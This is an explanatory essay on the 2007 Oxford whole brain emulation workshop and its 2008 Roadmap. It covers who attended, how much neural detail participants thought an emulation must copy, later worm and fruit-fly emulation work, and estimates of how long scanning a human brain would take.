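# The 2007 Oxford workshop on whole brain emulation

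## What was the workshop, and what came out of it?

The Whole Brain Emulation Workshop, on whether anyone could scan a human brain and run it as software, took place in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at Oxford University, hosted it, and about a dozen people came. In 2008 FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, and his colleague Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, published *Whole Brain Emulation*, a long technical report that grew out of the workshop. People in the field call it the Roadmap, after its subtitle.

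### The idea

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals along branching fibres, and when enough arrive together it sends a brief electrical pulse down an outgoing fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where that pulse affects the next neuron, usually by triggering the release of a chemical. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion synapses, and most neuroscientists think that memories and skills are stored largely in the pattern and strength of those connections.

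Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", means scanning a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator for an old games console copies what the console's processor and memory do, step by step, but ignores the voltages in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains, using "simulation" for a model that reproduces only some of a system's properties and "emulation" for one that reproduces all the relevant ones, including the internal chain of causes.

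They also give a formal version in a footnote. Take a system whose state x changes by a rule f under inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the states of the two systems are matched one to one. A giant lookup table of somebody's responses might simulate that person but would not emulate them.

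Taken strictly, this definition rules out emulating brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom respond that real brains work despite a good deal of noise, so if a copy's errors stayed below the noise level, its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. This seems reasonable, though it means nobody could check an emulation by comparing it with the original pulse for pulse.

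Whole brain emulation appeals partly because it seems to require little theory. According to the Roadmap, an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules that determine how the brain's state changes from one moment to the next. It does not need an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, or of how the brain as a whole produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is necessary, because researchers must know which data matter and be able to tell whether the result is right.

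Success can mean several things, so the Roadmap sets out levels of success criteria. The first levels are a parts list and a complete scan, followed by a model that shows basic brain activity, such as sleep and waking. A higher level is an "individual brain emulation", which keeps most of the memories and skills of the original brain. The highest levels are filling a person's social role, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original. The Roadmap includes these last three for completeness but mostly sets them aside.

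### Two earlier proposals

By 2007, uploading had long been a staple of science fiction, and philosophers used it in thought experiments, but there were few technical treatments of it. Two of these were by people whom Sandberg and Bostrom thank as workshop participants.

Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, wrote a technical report in 1989 that the Roadmap calls the first attempt at a careful analysis of brain emulation. The report describes in detail how electron microscopes could process samples of one brain in parallel and how image-analysis software could reconstruct the cells. Merkle predicted that a complete map of the cell connections in a brain as large as a human's was only a few decades away.

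Eugene Leitl's 1995 sketch starts with a frozen brain, cut into cubes less than a millimetre across. Technicians could thaw the cubes one at a time and stain them. Leitl suggested several ways to scan them, including X-ray holography, tomography with X-rays or neutrons, electron microscopy of very thin slices, and wearing the tissue away layer by layer while analysing what comes off. Several of these methods had obvious problems, such as beams that could damage the tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the sketch is detailed about freezing but vaguer about the scanning method and about running the resulting emulation.

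### Who came, and to discuss what

FHI belonged to the philosophy faculty, which made it an unusual host for a meeting about microscopes. Bostrom had founded it in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the technology writer James Martin. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had three salaried researchers besides the director, was always short of money, and was busy with an EU-funded project on the ethics of human enhancement. He describes the workshop as field-building, which meant persuading specialists that a neglected topic deserved study and showing that they could make progress on it.

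The workshop's stated aims were to develop ideas about the feasibility of whole brain emulation, give technology forecasting a firmer basis and encourage discussion between disciplines. The Oxford Martin School's event listing, *Workshop* (2007), gives the invited fields as computational neuroscience, brain-scanning technology, computing and neurobiology, and the Roadmap adds nanotechnology.

The workshop excluded ethics, personal identity, theory of mind and social effects. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that such discussions would go better with a fuller understanding of the brain, so the workshop would work on that first and leave the rest to later meetings. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a secondary source, lists ethical considerations among the topics, but that looks like a mistake, since one of the organisers also wrote at the time that they had deliberately set such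 questions aside. FHI researchers later returned to these questions, and Sandberg lists later papers on the ethics and dangers of brain emulation.

The Roadmap thanks thirteen people as workshop participants. Four of them worked directly on the problem of getting a brain into a computer:

- John Fiala reconstructed neurons from stacks of electron-microscope images.
- Kenneth Hayworth was developing a machine to cut brain tissue into long ribbons of very thin slices.
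- Bruce McCormick, of Texas A&M University, had invented a microscope that slices and images tissue in the same pass. He died later in 2007, and the Roadmap carries a dedication to him.
- Randal Koene built computational models of neural tissue.

Merkle and Robert Freitas came from nanotechnology, where Freitas had written at length on medical robots small enough to work inside the body. Robin Hanson, an economist, had in 1994 published the first look at what copyable minds would do to an economy. The other six were Leitl, Todd Huffman, Peter Passaro and three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rebecca Roache and Nick Shackel. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists Hanson, Hayworth, Huffman and Koene as participants in a follow-up meeting.

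It isn't certain that all thirteen guests attended. Hanson counted a "dozen attendees", but thirteen guests plus Sandberg and Bostrom makes fifteen. He also said that most of them were scientists who scan and model brains, which fits the list badly, because at least six of the thirteen were philosophers, nanotechnologists or, in Hanson's own case, an economist. He may have been rounding, or leaving out the local philosophers. Some people on the list may also have sent comments without attending. The evidence of attendance is clearest for Hanson, who wrote about being there, and Fiala, who according to Sandberg and Bostrom introduced a scale of modelling detail during the meeting.

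A programme would settle the matter, but none seems to survive online. No slides or recordings seem to survive there either, although an organiser said that FHI would try to release the slides. The participants' remarks are therefore known only from second-hand accounts.

### The mood in the room

Hanson wrote the best contemporary account, a blog post called *Scientists as Parrots*, as soon as the meeting ended. It appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog with links to FHI. He found the scientists professional, alert to complications, and "mostly excited and optimistic" about scanning, modelling and emulating large brain areas. They were also optimistic about doing this for the whole brains of many kinds of animal, and eventually of humans.

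Then somebody asked whether the participants would sign a consensus statement on more precisely how feasible they thought emulation was and how soon it would come. The scientists worried about their funding. Their research was expensive, they usually described it to funding agencies in other terms, and they expected the agencies to react badly to the phrase "whole brain emulation". Hanson concluded that scientists tell funders and everyone else what funders want to hear. He wished for prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, to show whether the agencies had good reasons to be negative. One commenter objected that a market could expose a prejudice about feasibility, but could do nothing about funders who thought the research wouldn't benefit humanity.

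An organiser gave a milder account in a reply under the same post, saying that the scientists already found it hard to get money for such work, whatever they called it. According to the reply, some hoped that FHI would build a community around the subject. The scientists disagreed about the label, as some thought that explaining the larger goal would help them with funders and others feared the opposite. The organiser added that the purpose was to learn the state of the art, the rate of progress and the remaining difficulties, and had never been to promote the field or raise money for it. The organiser who replied was probably Bostrom, since another commenter on Overcoming Bias refers to "Nick's summary" and the reply mentions the scientists "we had invited". But Nick Shackel also worked at FHI, so this isn't certain.

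The two accounts are compatible. Neither contains any sign that the scientists held back because they privately doubted the idea, and the organiser does not dispute that the mood was hopeful. But that mood is weak evidence of expert opinion, because people who accept an invitation to a workshop on brain emulation tend to take the idea seriously already. Hanson, who reported their optimism, was also an enthusiast. When the Roadmap came out, he called it "a major milestone" on Overcoming Bias, on what he thought was the most likely route to artificial intelligence.

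### How the Roadmap came about

The workshop produced no joint statement, and the Roadmap was its only substantial product. Sandberg and Bostrom say that it combines an earlier white paper, which they circulated among the participants, with additions that participants suggested before, during and after the meeting.

Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation and in which Koene is a leading figure, gives a different account. The website for its planned update describes the 2008 report as a compilation of articles by the thirteen participants, edited by Sandberg and Bostrom. The Roadmap's own account is probably more reliable, because it dates from the time and the report names two authors and has no signed chapters. The report also presents some opinions as its authors' own ("our view is") and attributes others to the participants, as when it reports an informal poll on how much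 of the brain's detail an emulation must copy. It is safest to assume that claims not attributed to the participants are Sandberg and Bostrom's. They call the document a first draft.

They also knew that writing about a technology that doesn't exist can easily become vague speculation. Their remedy came from *Falsifiable design* (2007), which Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, had published on the blog Unenumerated less than four months before the workshop. Szabo starts from enablement, the requirement in patent law that an inventor describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it. Proposals for far-off technologies don't meet this requirement. For example, no one can use Eric Drexler's designs to build a machine that assembles objects molecule by molecule.

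Szabo suggests relaxing the requirement so that the description must enable a research project, but not necessarily a device. The project would be a series of experiments that would lead to a working invention if they succeeded and show that the design probably can't work if they failed. The amount of experiment needed depends on the field. A proof may be enough in computer science, and spacecraft orbits can safely be calculated in advance. Chemistry and biology are far less predictable, so designers in those fields have to list every assumption that no laboratory has tested, identify the uncertainties and propose tests to reduce them. Szabo dismisses designs that nobody can test, whatever the excuse, as "entertaining science fiction".

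Brain emulation plainly belongs with the unpredictable fields, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept the obligation. (They also hold up Merkle's 1989 report as a good example of falsifiable design. Szabo's post has Merkle in a different role, as someone who had paid to have his body frozen in the hope of future repair.) Their list of assumptions includes these:

- Brain activity is computable, or any uncomputable part of it makes no difference to behaviour.
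- Scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to model them accurately.
- A computer that someone could really build can run the model.
- The brain and some parts of the body are enough, without the whole body.

The most important assumption is scale separation, the condition that large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the detail below some scale. The report states outright that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such scale. Szabo was asking for this kind of explicit statement of what would prove the idea wrong. The report gives much less space to testing a finished emulation. Its chapter on validation, which covers how anyone would know that an emulation had worked, takes up one page out of about 130.

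### The 2019 review

Eleven years later, some of the participants reviewed the document. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Oxford Roadmap Review* (2019) announced an online workshop for 1 June, with some of the 2007 group and some newer researchers, as the start of a "critical review". The organisers promised a written summary, but none seems to have appeared. The fullest written account is therefore an essay by Koene (2019), *Where We Go From Here*, which dates the event to 16 June. Koene lists five speakers, and only Hayworth had been on the 2007 list.

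Koene calls the first roadmap "necessarily incomplete" and says that it concentrated on a subset of the problems. The table of contents supports this, with fifteen pages on scanning and about as many in an appendix on trends in computer hardware, but only about one on estimating a model's parameters from a scan. His most specific complaint is that the report had little on electrophysiology, the recording of electrical activity in living tissue, especially on recording from very many places in a brain at once. He considers such recordings crucial for working out what the parts of a brain do.

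By 2019, Koene thought that preserving brain tissue was a solved scientific problem and that imaging it increasingly looked like an engineering problem. He saw the hard part as turning the resulting map into a working model. Even a complete map is "the image of the sea, not the sea roiling", and nobody had a systematic way to build a model from one or agreed criteria for judging whether the model was a success. Koene wanted the next roadmap to address both gaps for a fruit fly, which has about 135,000 neurons, before it covered humans.

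## How much of the brain's detail did participants think must be copied?

A human brain contains about 10^26 atoms, and no foreseeable computer could track each of them. Emulation is practical only if engineers can leave out most of this detail and still reproduce the brain's behaviour. Workshop participants had views on whether this was possible, but nobody knew in 2007 and the question is still open.

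### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom put the question in terms of scale separation. When the processes in a system differ greatly in size or speed, the large, slow ones may hardly depend on the details of the small, fast ones, and a model of the large ones can then work alone. One example is a laser. Its light comes from atoms interacting with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can calculate how the different modes of the beam grow and decay without following any atoms. A computer has scale separation too, because a programmer can ignore the varying currents in its circuits and think in ones and zeros. A turbulent fluid doesn't. Small eddies keep disturbing large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow means simulating the small scale as well. (This is a little too strong, since engineers get useful approximate answers from models that average over the small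 eddies.)

If brains are like turbulence, emulation fails, because a model that omits influences from below its chosen scale doesn't follow the same rules as the brain. Such a model might still interest biologists, but it would only be a simulation. A model of every atom would avoid the problem in principle, and Sandberg and Bostrom list the atomic scale as a possible cut-off, but it would take a very large amount of computation.

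*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, the workshop's 2008 report, suggests that a model might not need detail below the level of the synapse. A simple rule for how signals change the synapse's strength could replace its detailed chemistry. Alternatively, the model might need to track concentrations of molecules, but not single molecules. The report considers it less likely that the smallest units could be whole minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. It also cites an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. This shows that small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour, but not that single molecules matter.

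A reviewer on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities explained the idea in November 2008 using the example of a car, which depends on molecules but can be understood in terms of pistons and cylinders. The reviewer guessed that the brain's cut-off was somewhere below the neuron. The analogy may make emulation look too easy, because engineers design cars and computers to keep small-scale effects from spreading, and nothing guarantees that evolution did the same for brains.

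### The eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of modelling detail, adapted from Fiala's, has eleven levels. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions, joined by a wiring plan common to the species |
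| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual pulses and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents in each part of a cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes |
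| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

At level 4 a neuron is little more than a running total. In a common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, incoming pulses push a voltage V up or down, and it otherwise leaks back to its resting value at a speed set by the constant τ:

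τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input

When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The model omits the neuron's shape, so it makes no difference where on its branches a signal arrives.

In a real neuron, signals arriving on the same branch can combine in complicated ways, so parts of one cell work rather like small networks. Level 5 models allow for this by dividing the neuron into compartments, each short enough to have roughly one voltage throughout. They treat each compartment as an electrical circuit in which the cell membrane is a capacitor and the ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through, are variable resistors. The approach goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve pulse. At the time, calculating one pulse took eight hours on a hand-cranked machine.

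Level 6 adds chemistry. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, can change how a whole circuit responds, and about 200 chemicals take part in synaptic plasticity, the strengthening and weakening of synapses that underlies learning. An emulation without plasticity could not form new long-term memories. Sandberg and Bostrom think a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters observe, but they don't know whether a model must include the full chemical chain.

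The middle of the scale is attractive because the two ends are hard for different reasons. A level 1 model needs little computing power, but it requires a theory of what the brain is computing, which nobody has. The physics at level 10 is simple, but the model would need the position of every molecule.

### What the poll found

In an informal poll at the workshop, participants gave their views on how much detail an emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom report an apparent consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about less detailed models. Two others suggested that elements of levels 8 to 9 might be necessary at first, but that most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 to 5 once researchers understood the basics.

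Fiala thought emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one individual's brain. It would probably need level 6 or a more detailed level to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute. Other participants put the minimum for individuality at level 5.

The poll shows which levels of detail Sandberg and Bostrom built their report around, but it gives little evidence about how much detail an emulation must copy. They don't report the poll's wording or the number of votes. If everyone voted, the four dissenters made up about a third of those present. The voters were also the self-selected group whose optimism Hanson had noted. The consensus was loose, since the Roadmap estimates that a level 6 emulation needs ten million times as much computing power as a level 4 one.

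A much larger survey is now available for comparison. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie questioned 312 neuroscientists in 2024 and reported the answers in *What are memories made of?* (2025). Thirty-three came from a list of researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details.

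That does not clearly favour level 4 or 5, because the respondents disagreed about how finely someone would have to examine a preserved brain to recover a memory. Most thought that the atomic details of molecules were irrelevant and that structures about 500 nanometres across were essential. They gave no clear answer between those limits, although a majority thought it necessary to record the types and locations of at least some individual biological molecules. This suggests a need for more detail than the Oxford consensus, although the two scales don't match exactly and recovering a memory is a different task from running a brain.

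Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded to the survey, and about a quarter of those didn't finish. One author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. The survey is still a far better guide to expert opinion than the 2007 poll, and its respondents agreed with each other less.

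### Copying a brain without understanding it

Levels 4 to 6 are useful targets only if researchers can copy a brain without first working out how it thinks, as Sandberg and Bostrom argue they can. For example, if synchronised rhythms bind separate features into one concept, a modeller would not need to know this, because a correct model of the neurons and their connections would produce the rhythms anyway.

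The Roadmap concedes that modellers still need some understanding, and this concession is larger than it sounds. Someone writing an emulator for an old games console can look up what each processor instruction does, but a neuroscientist has to find out by experiment how each kind of neuron and synapse responds. The Roadmap cites an estimate of as many as 10,000 types of neuron. It claims, in effect, that modellers can emulate a brain by understanding its parts without understanding the whole, but in 2008 nobody understood even the parts well enough.

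The kind of scan the Roadmap prefers destroys the brain, which makes this harder. Microscopes would record the shapes of dead cells, and software would have to infer from those shapes how the living cells had behaved. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "the hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan.

Some of a synapse's function can be inferred from its appearance under an electron microscope. Synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, and those with a thin layer seem to inhibit it. The packets that hold a synapse's chemicals also differ in size and appearance. Large packets with dark centres, for example, may contain dopamine, noradrenaline or serotonin, but their appearance doesn't reveal which. The evidence for whole neurons is also mixed. For one large type of neuron in the cortex, two studies found a link between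 shape and firing pattern, and another found none.

The clearest counterexample is the silent synapse, which looks like a working synapse in electron micrographs but lacks a receptor called AMPA and passes on no normal signal until stimulation activates it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this suggests function can't be read from electron microscopy alone. They propose array tomography, which combines images of structure with stains for particular molecules and could probably detect the receptor.

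Fitting a model to recordings of a cell's activity also has problems. Different combinations of ion-channel settings can produce the same activity, but the combinations that work form narrow, separate regions among all the possible ones, so a rough guess will usually miss them.

Inferring function from structure is still "an unsolved challenge", according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They say that researchers very rarely have structural and functional data from the same animal. They recommend experiments that switch particular neurons on or off and record what happens, because observation alone is often not enough to determine a model's settings.

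Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked how likely it was that a preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median answer was 40% if recordings came only from other members of the species, and 62% if they came from the same animal before its death. This suggests that respondents expected structure alone to lack some of what matters, though not necessarily much.

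### The list of complications

The Roadmap has a table of thirteen things that a model of neurons and synapses might leave out, with informal estimates of how likely each is to matter and how much trouble it would cause. Grouped by likelihood, the ratings are:

| Needed for emulation? | Complication | Difficulty if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Brief changes in synapses after repeated use; undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators; undiscovered ion channels | Minor |
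| Likely | The spinal cord | Minor |
| Somewhat likely | Signalling chemicals that spread between cells; the body's chemistry; new neurons and remodelled connections | Medium |
| Possible | Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Minor |
| Possible | Electrical effects of neurons on their neighbours | Medium |
| Very unlikely | True randomness | Medium to profound |
| Very unlikely | Ongoing brain activity; quantum computation; analogue computation | Profound |

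It is suspiciously convenient that Sandberg and Bostrom thought the details likely to matter would all be easy to add, while those that could ruin the project were all very unlikely to matter.

There are good arguments that the features in the "very unlikely" group are very unlikely to need copying. The quantum states that a quantum computer needs would break down in the brain about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate. A digital model can approximate analogue signals as closely as it needs to. With M bits per value, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about 20 log10(2^M) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit, so a modest number of bits makes the error smaller than the brain's own noise.

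A scan of dead tissue can't record ongoing brain activity, so Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation to lose its memories of the time just before the scan, but not its older ones. They pointed to people who had recovered after their brain activity stopped during near-drowning in cold water. Later evidence fits this. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of preservation methods, cites a surgical procedure that cools patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, with little effect on long-term memory. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), worms that had learned a behaviour before researchers froze them still showed it after thawing, though no independent group has repeated this experiment.

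The low difficulty ratings are less convincing. Sandberg and Bostrom call the difficulty of undiscovered neuromodulators minor because they would resemble the known ones. But elsewhere they write that modelling all such chemicals is "probably crucial" and "a sizeable challenge", and they count more than 200 already known. Resembling the known neuromodulators therefore doesn't make the undiscovered ones a minor problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still omit neuromodulation.

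Glia raise the same difficulty. Some insulate axons, others regulate the chemistry around synapses, and calcium waves spread through networks of glia and affect nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that including glia would increase the storage needed at least tenfold but the computing needed by much less, because glia act over seconds, while nerve pulses last about a millisecond.

At the 2023 workshop, Renaud Jolivet, a cellular neuroscientist at Maastricht University, complained that the earlier speakers had ignored glia. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of the talk, glia should be included because they make up 80% of the cells in the cortex, contribute to the brain's computing, and change structure over time. Jolivet added that the field lacked computational models of what glia do.

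The 80% figure is weak evidence, since a cell type can be numerous without carrying information. (In the brain as a whole, glia and neurons are about equally common.) The lack of models is a better objection to the rating of "minor", because adding compartments to a program is easy only if somebody knows what equations to put in them. It doesn't count against the rating of "possible", which remains about right because Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the functional importance of glia as poorly understood.

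### Worms

Near the end of the Roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom write that there don't appear to be "any obstacles to attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today". This is easy to defend as a claim about attempting, since computers of the time could already run compartment models of an insect-sized brain. But they concede in the next sentence that the wiring of even modestly complex animals' brains was largely unknown, and the lack of data turned out to be the main obstacle.

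The obvious first animal to emulate was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Researchers had published the complete wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that the neurons' electrical properties were still mostly unknown, probably because the cells are so small and hard to study. They suggest that snails or fruit flies might be better targets.

The worm is still difficult to emulate. Zanichelli and colleagues report models that follow its wiring, control a simulated body and reproduce specific behaviours, but these fall well short of a whole worm. In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of a worm emulation by about 2045, nearly sixty years after the worm's wiring became available.

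One reason may be that the wiring diagram omits many of the connections. At the 2023 workshop, Barry Bentley presented recordings of activity across the worm's nervous system. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, synapses directly joined only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity was correlated. That figure may overstate how much the diagram omits, because two neurons can also fire together when a third drives both or when a chain of synapses links them. Bentley's other evidence is more direct. Most of the worm's receptors for neurotransmitters are on cells with no synapse from the cells that release them, so the chemicals must be spreading through the fluid between cells. Sandberg and Bostrom rated this complication only "somewhat likely" to matter.

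### Flies

Fruit flies have had more success. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who is also one of the authors of the 2025 report on brain emulation, and his colleagues published a model of a fly's whole brain, based on a new connectome. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how simple it was. Every neuron was an integrate-and-fire unit with the same threshold, the same resting voltage and the same timing. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

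w_ij = c × A_ij

where A_ij is the number of synapses between them, counted as negative if they are inhibitory, and c is one constant for the entire brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. When they artificially activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that control feeding.

This is a remarkable result for a level 4 model with almost nothing fitted to data, and it is some evidence for scale separation in this circuit. But Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues add that feeding is instinctive, so the model doesn't show that a scan can capture anything an individual fly has learned.

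In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and produced several behaviours. A video spread widely, and Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, who had spoken at the 2023 workshop, seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and calls the fly a work in progress and a first step.

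Two weeks later, other researchers showed why a moving body is weak evidence. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they used deep learning to make a network based on the worm's connectome control a fly's body. Realistic movement may therefore come from the training rather than the wiring. Carboncopies, which Koene helps to lead, responded to Eon's video by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria.

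Eon's model also lacked the nerve cord, a large part of the fly's nervous system and its counterpart to a spinal cord. The connectome it used covers only the brain, so the link from brain to muscles had to come from another source. A map that includes the cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026, suggests that the omission matters. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, much of the control of behaviour lies in local circuits rather than in one central place. Sandberg and Bostrom were right to call the spinal cord a likely requirement.

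Another map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Its release in 2026 led to many online demonstrations, including a fly that seemed to play the video game Beat Saber. Mineault looked at those whose code was available and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Mineault found that most of them did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly could play only the one piece of music it had learned, and it made little use of what it saw.

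Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a much better test in 2008, which was to train an insect or a snail, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation remembers the training. Nobody seems to have done this yet. At the 2023 workshop, one group proposed a similar test in which they would upload the simplest possible set of neurons and check that a memory had survived. The proposal won second prize, $2,000 towards writing a detailed plan.

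## How did they expect a human brain to be scanned?

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first scans to destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve it straight after death or freeze it, then cut it into very thin slices and image them under a microscope. Software would line up the images and follow each neuron from one slice to the next. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on this approach because it needed the simplest technology, and discussed scanning living brains in an appendix.

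### Why not scan a living brain?

The parts that matter include the thinnest axons and the necks of the small knobs on which many synapses sit, both of which can be 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide or less. In 2008 the sharpest magnetic resonance images had voxels (the smallest volume elements of a three-dimensional image) more than 3,000 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes blurred anything smaller than about 200 nanometres. X-ray microscopes could resolve details of 30 nanometres, but the radiation doses this required killed cells.

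A preserved brain can be scanned with harsher methods than a living one, including staining it with heavy metals, slicing it with a knife and imaging it with an electron beam. The nanotechnologists at the workshop had more radical ideas. Merkle had proposed in 1994 that tiny machines take a brain apart atom by atom over three years and record where everything was. Freitas thought nanotechnology was better suited to scanning a brain without destroying it, using medical robots inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that nobody had a detailed design for the disassembling machines, which would probably be harder to build than machines that assemble objects atom by atom.

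The participants generally agreed that an emulation at levels 4 to 6 would need voxels of 5×5×50 nanometres. At 5 nanometres per pixel, a thin axon is about ten pixels wide, enough to follow its outline. The third dimension is larger because it is the thickness of a slice, which was typically 50 nanometres in studies of this kind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, connectome researchers now usually ask for 10 to 20 nanometres in every direction, so the 2007 figure was finer within each slice but coarser in depth.

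One problem with the consensus is that sharper images show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that if an emulation needed more detail than level 5, better resolution would help little, and scanners would have to map proteins and other molecules instead. The participants' range extended to level 6, which includes chemical concentrations, so a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres would not have been enough for the whole range.

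### Two machines

In McCormick's knife-edge scanning microscope, a diamond knife shaves a thin strip off a block of stained tissue set in plastic and lights the strip so that a microscope can record it. By 2008 the machine could resolve details of 0.3 micrometres in slices 0.5 micrometres thick. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that it could scan a mouse brain in a hundred hours. At the same speed, one machine would take about 16 years to scan a human brain.

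That resolution was good enough for blood vessels, cell bodies and the main branches of sparsely stained neurons. It was far too coarse for synapses and for the thinnest axons, which were a sixth as wide as the smallest detail it could show. The stain also had to soak through the whole block before cutting, which few stains could do. Because the knife cut the block in columns, it damaged a strip between neighbouring columns up to 5 micrometres wide, a hundred times the width of a fine axon.

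Hayworth's machine, the Automatic Tape-Collecting Lathe Ultramicrotome (ATLUM), only slices the tissue. A piece a few millimetres across turns on a steel axle, and a diamond knife peels off one slice per turn, less than 40 nanometres thick. The slice floats onto water, and a moving plastic tape immediately picks it up. Previously, someone had to scoop up each slice by hand with an eyelash. Technicians then stain the tape and put it in a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam across the surface and resolves details smaller than 5 nanometres. That resolution is enough to count the packets of chemicals inside a single synapse, but not to identify most of the molecules.

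The tape also lets researchers image the same slices more than once. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the example of tracing a circuit of about a hundred neurons through 10 cubic millimetres of visual tissue from a cat or monkey. ATLUM could slice the block in about three months. Imaging all of it at full resolution would take some 200 years, but researchers could first image the tape at low resolution to find the neurons they wanted, then image perhaps a thousandth of the volume in detail, which would take months. Machines that destroyed each slice after imaging it would have to record everything the first time, which would take 2,000 years.

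According to a footnote, Hayworth wrote the text on one of those rivals, so ATLUM's own developer may have written part of the comparison. The argument for keeping the slices is still sound.

### How long would a human brain take?

Sandberg and Bostrom then estimated the imaging time for a whole human brain. They don't give the volume they used, but about 1.4 litres, or 1.4×10^24 cubic nanometres, reproduces their figures:

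Voxels in the brain: 1.4×10^24 ÷ (5×5×50) ≈ 1.1×10^21

Voxels imaged at full resolution, if a tenth is enough: 1.1×10^20

Imaging speed: 1,000 microscopes × 1,000 beams × 10^6 voxels per second = 10^12 voxels per second

Time: 1.1×10^20 ÷ 10^12 = 1.1×10^8 seconds, or about 3.5 years

They rounded the imaging time to "less than 4 years", not including slicing. One ATLUM, the machine that would slice the brain, would need about 35,000 years at its 2008 speed, so they assumed a thousand machines, each ten times faster, which would finish in 3.5 years. Slicing and imaging would take about seven years in total if imaging started only after slicing finished, and less if the two overlapped.

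Two pages later, the same document gives the number of voxels as 1.4×10^21. This is probably a mistake, since it would require a brain of 1.75 litres, but it makes little difference to the imaging time, which would be 4.4 years.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It allows no time for breakdowns or for changing samples. It also assumes that nine-tenths of the brain can be imaged coarsely, on the grounds that the insides of cell bodies and the long nerve fibers of white matter need less detail. Imaging the whole brain finely would take 35 years. The estimate also assumes microscopes with a thousand beams, but in 2008 they had only one. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a thousand-beam microscope "appears reachable within the next ten years", because chip makers were developing similar machines to draw circuits.

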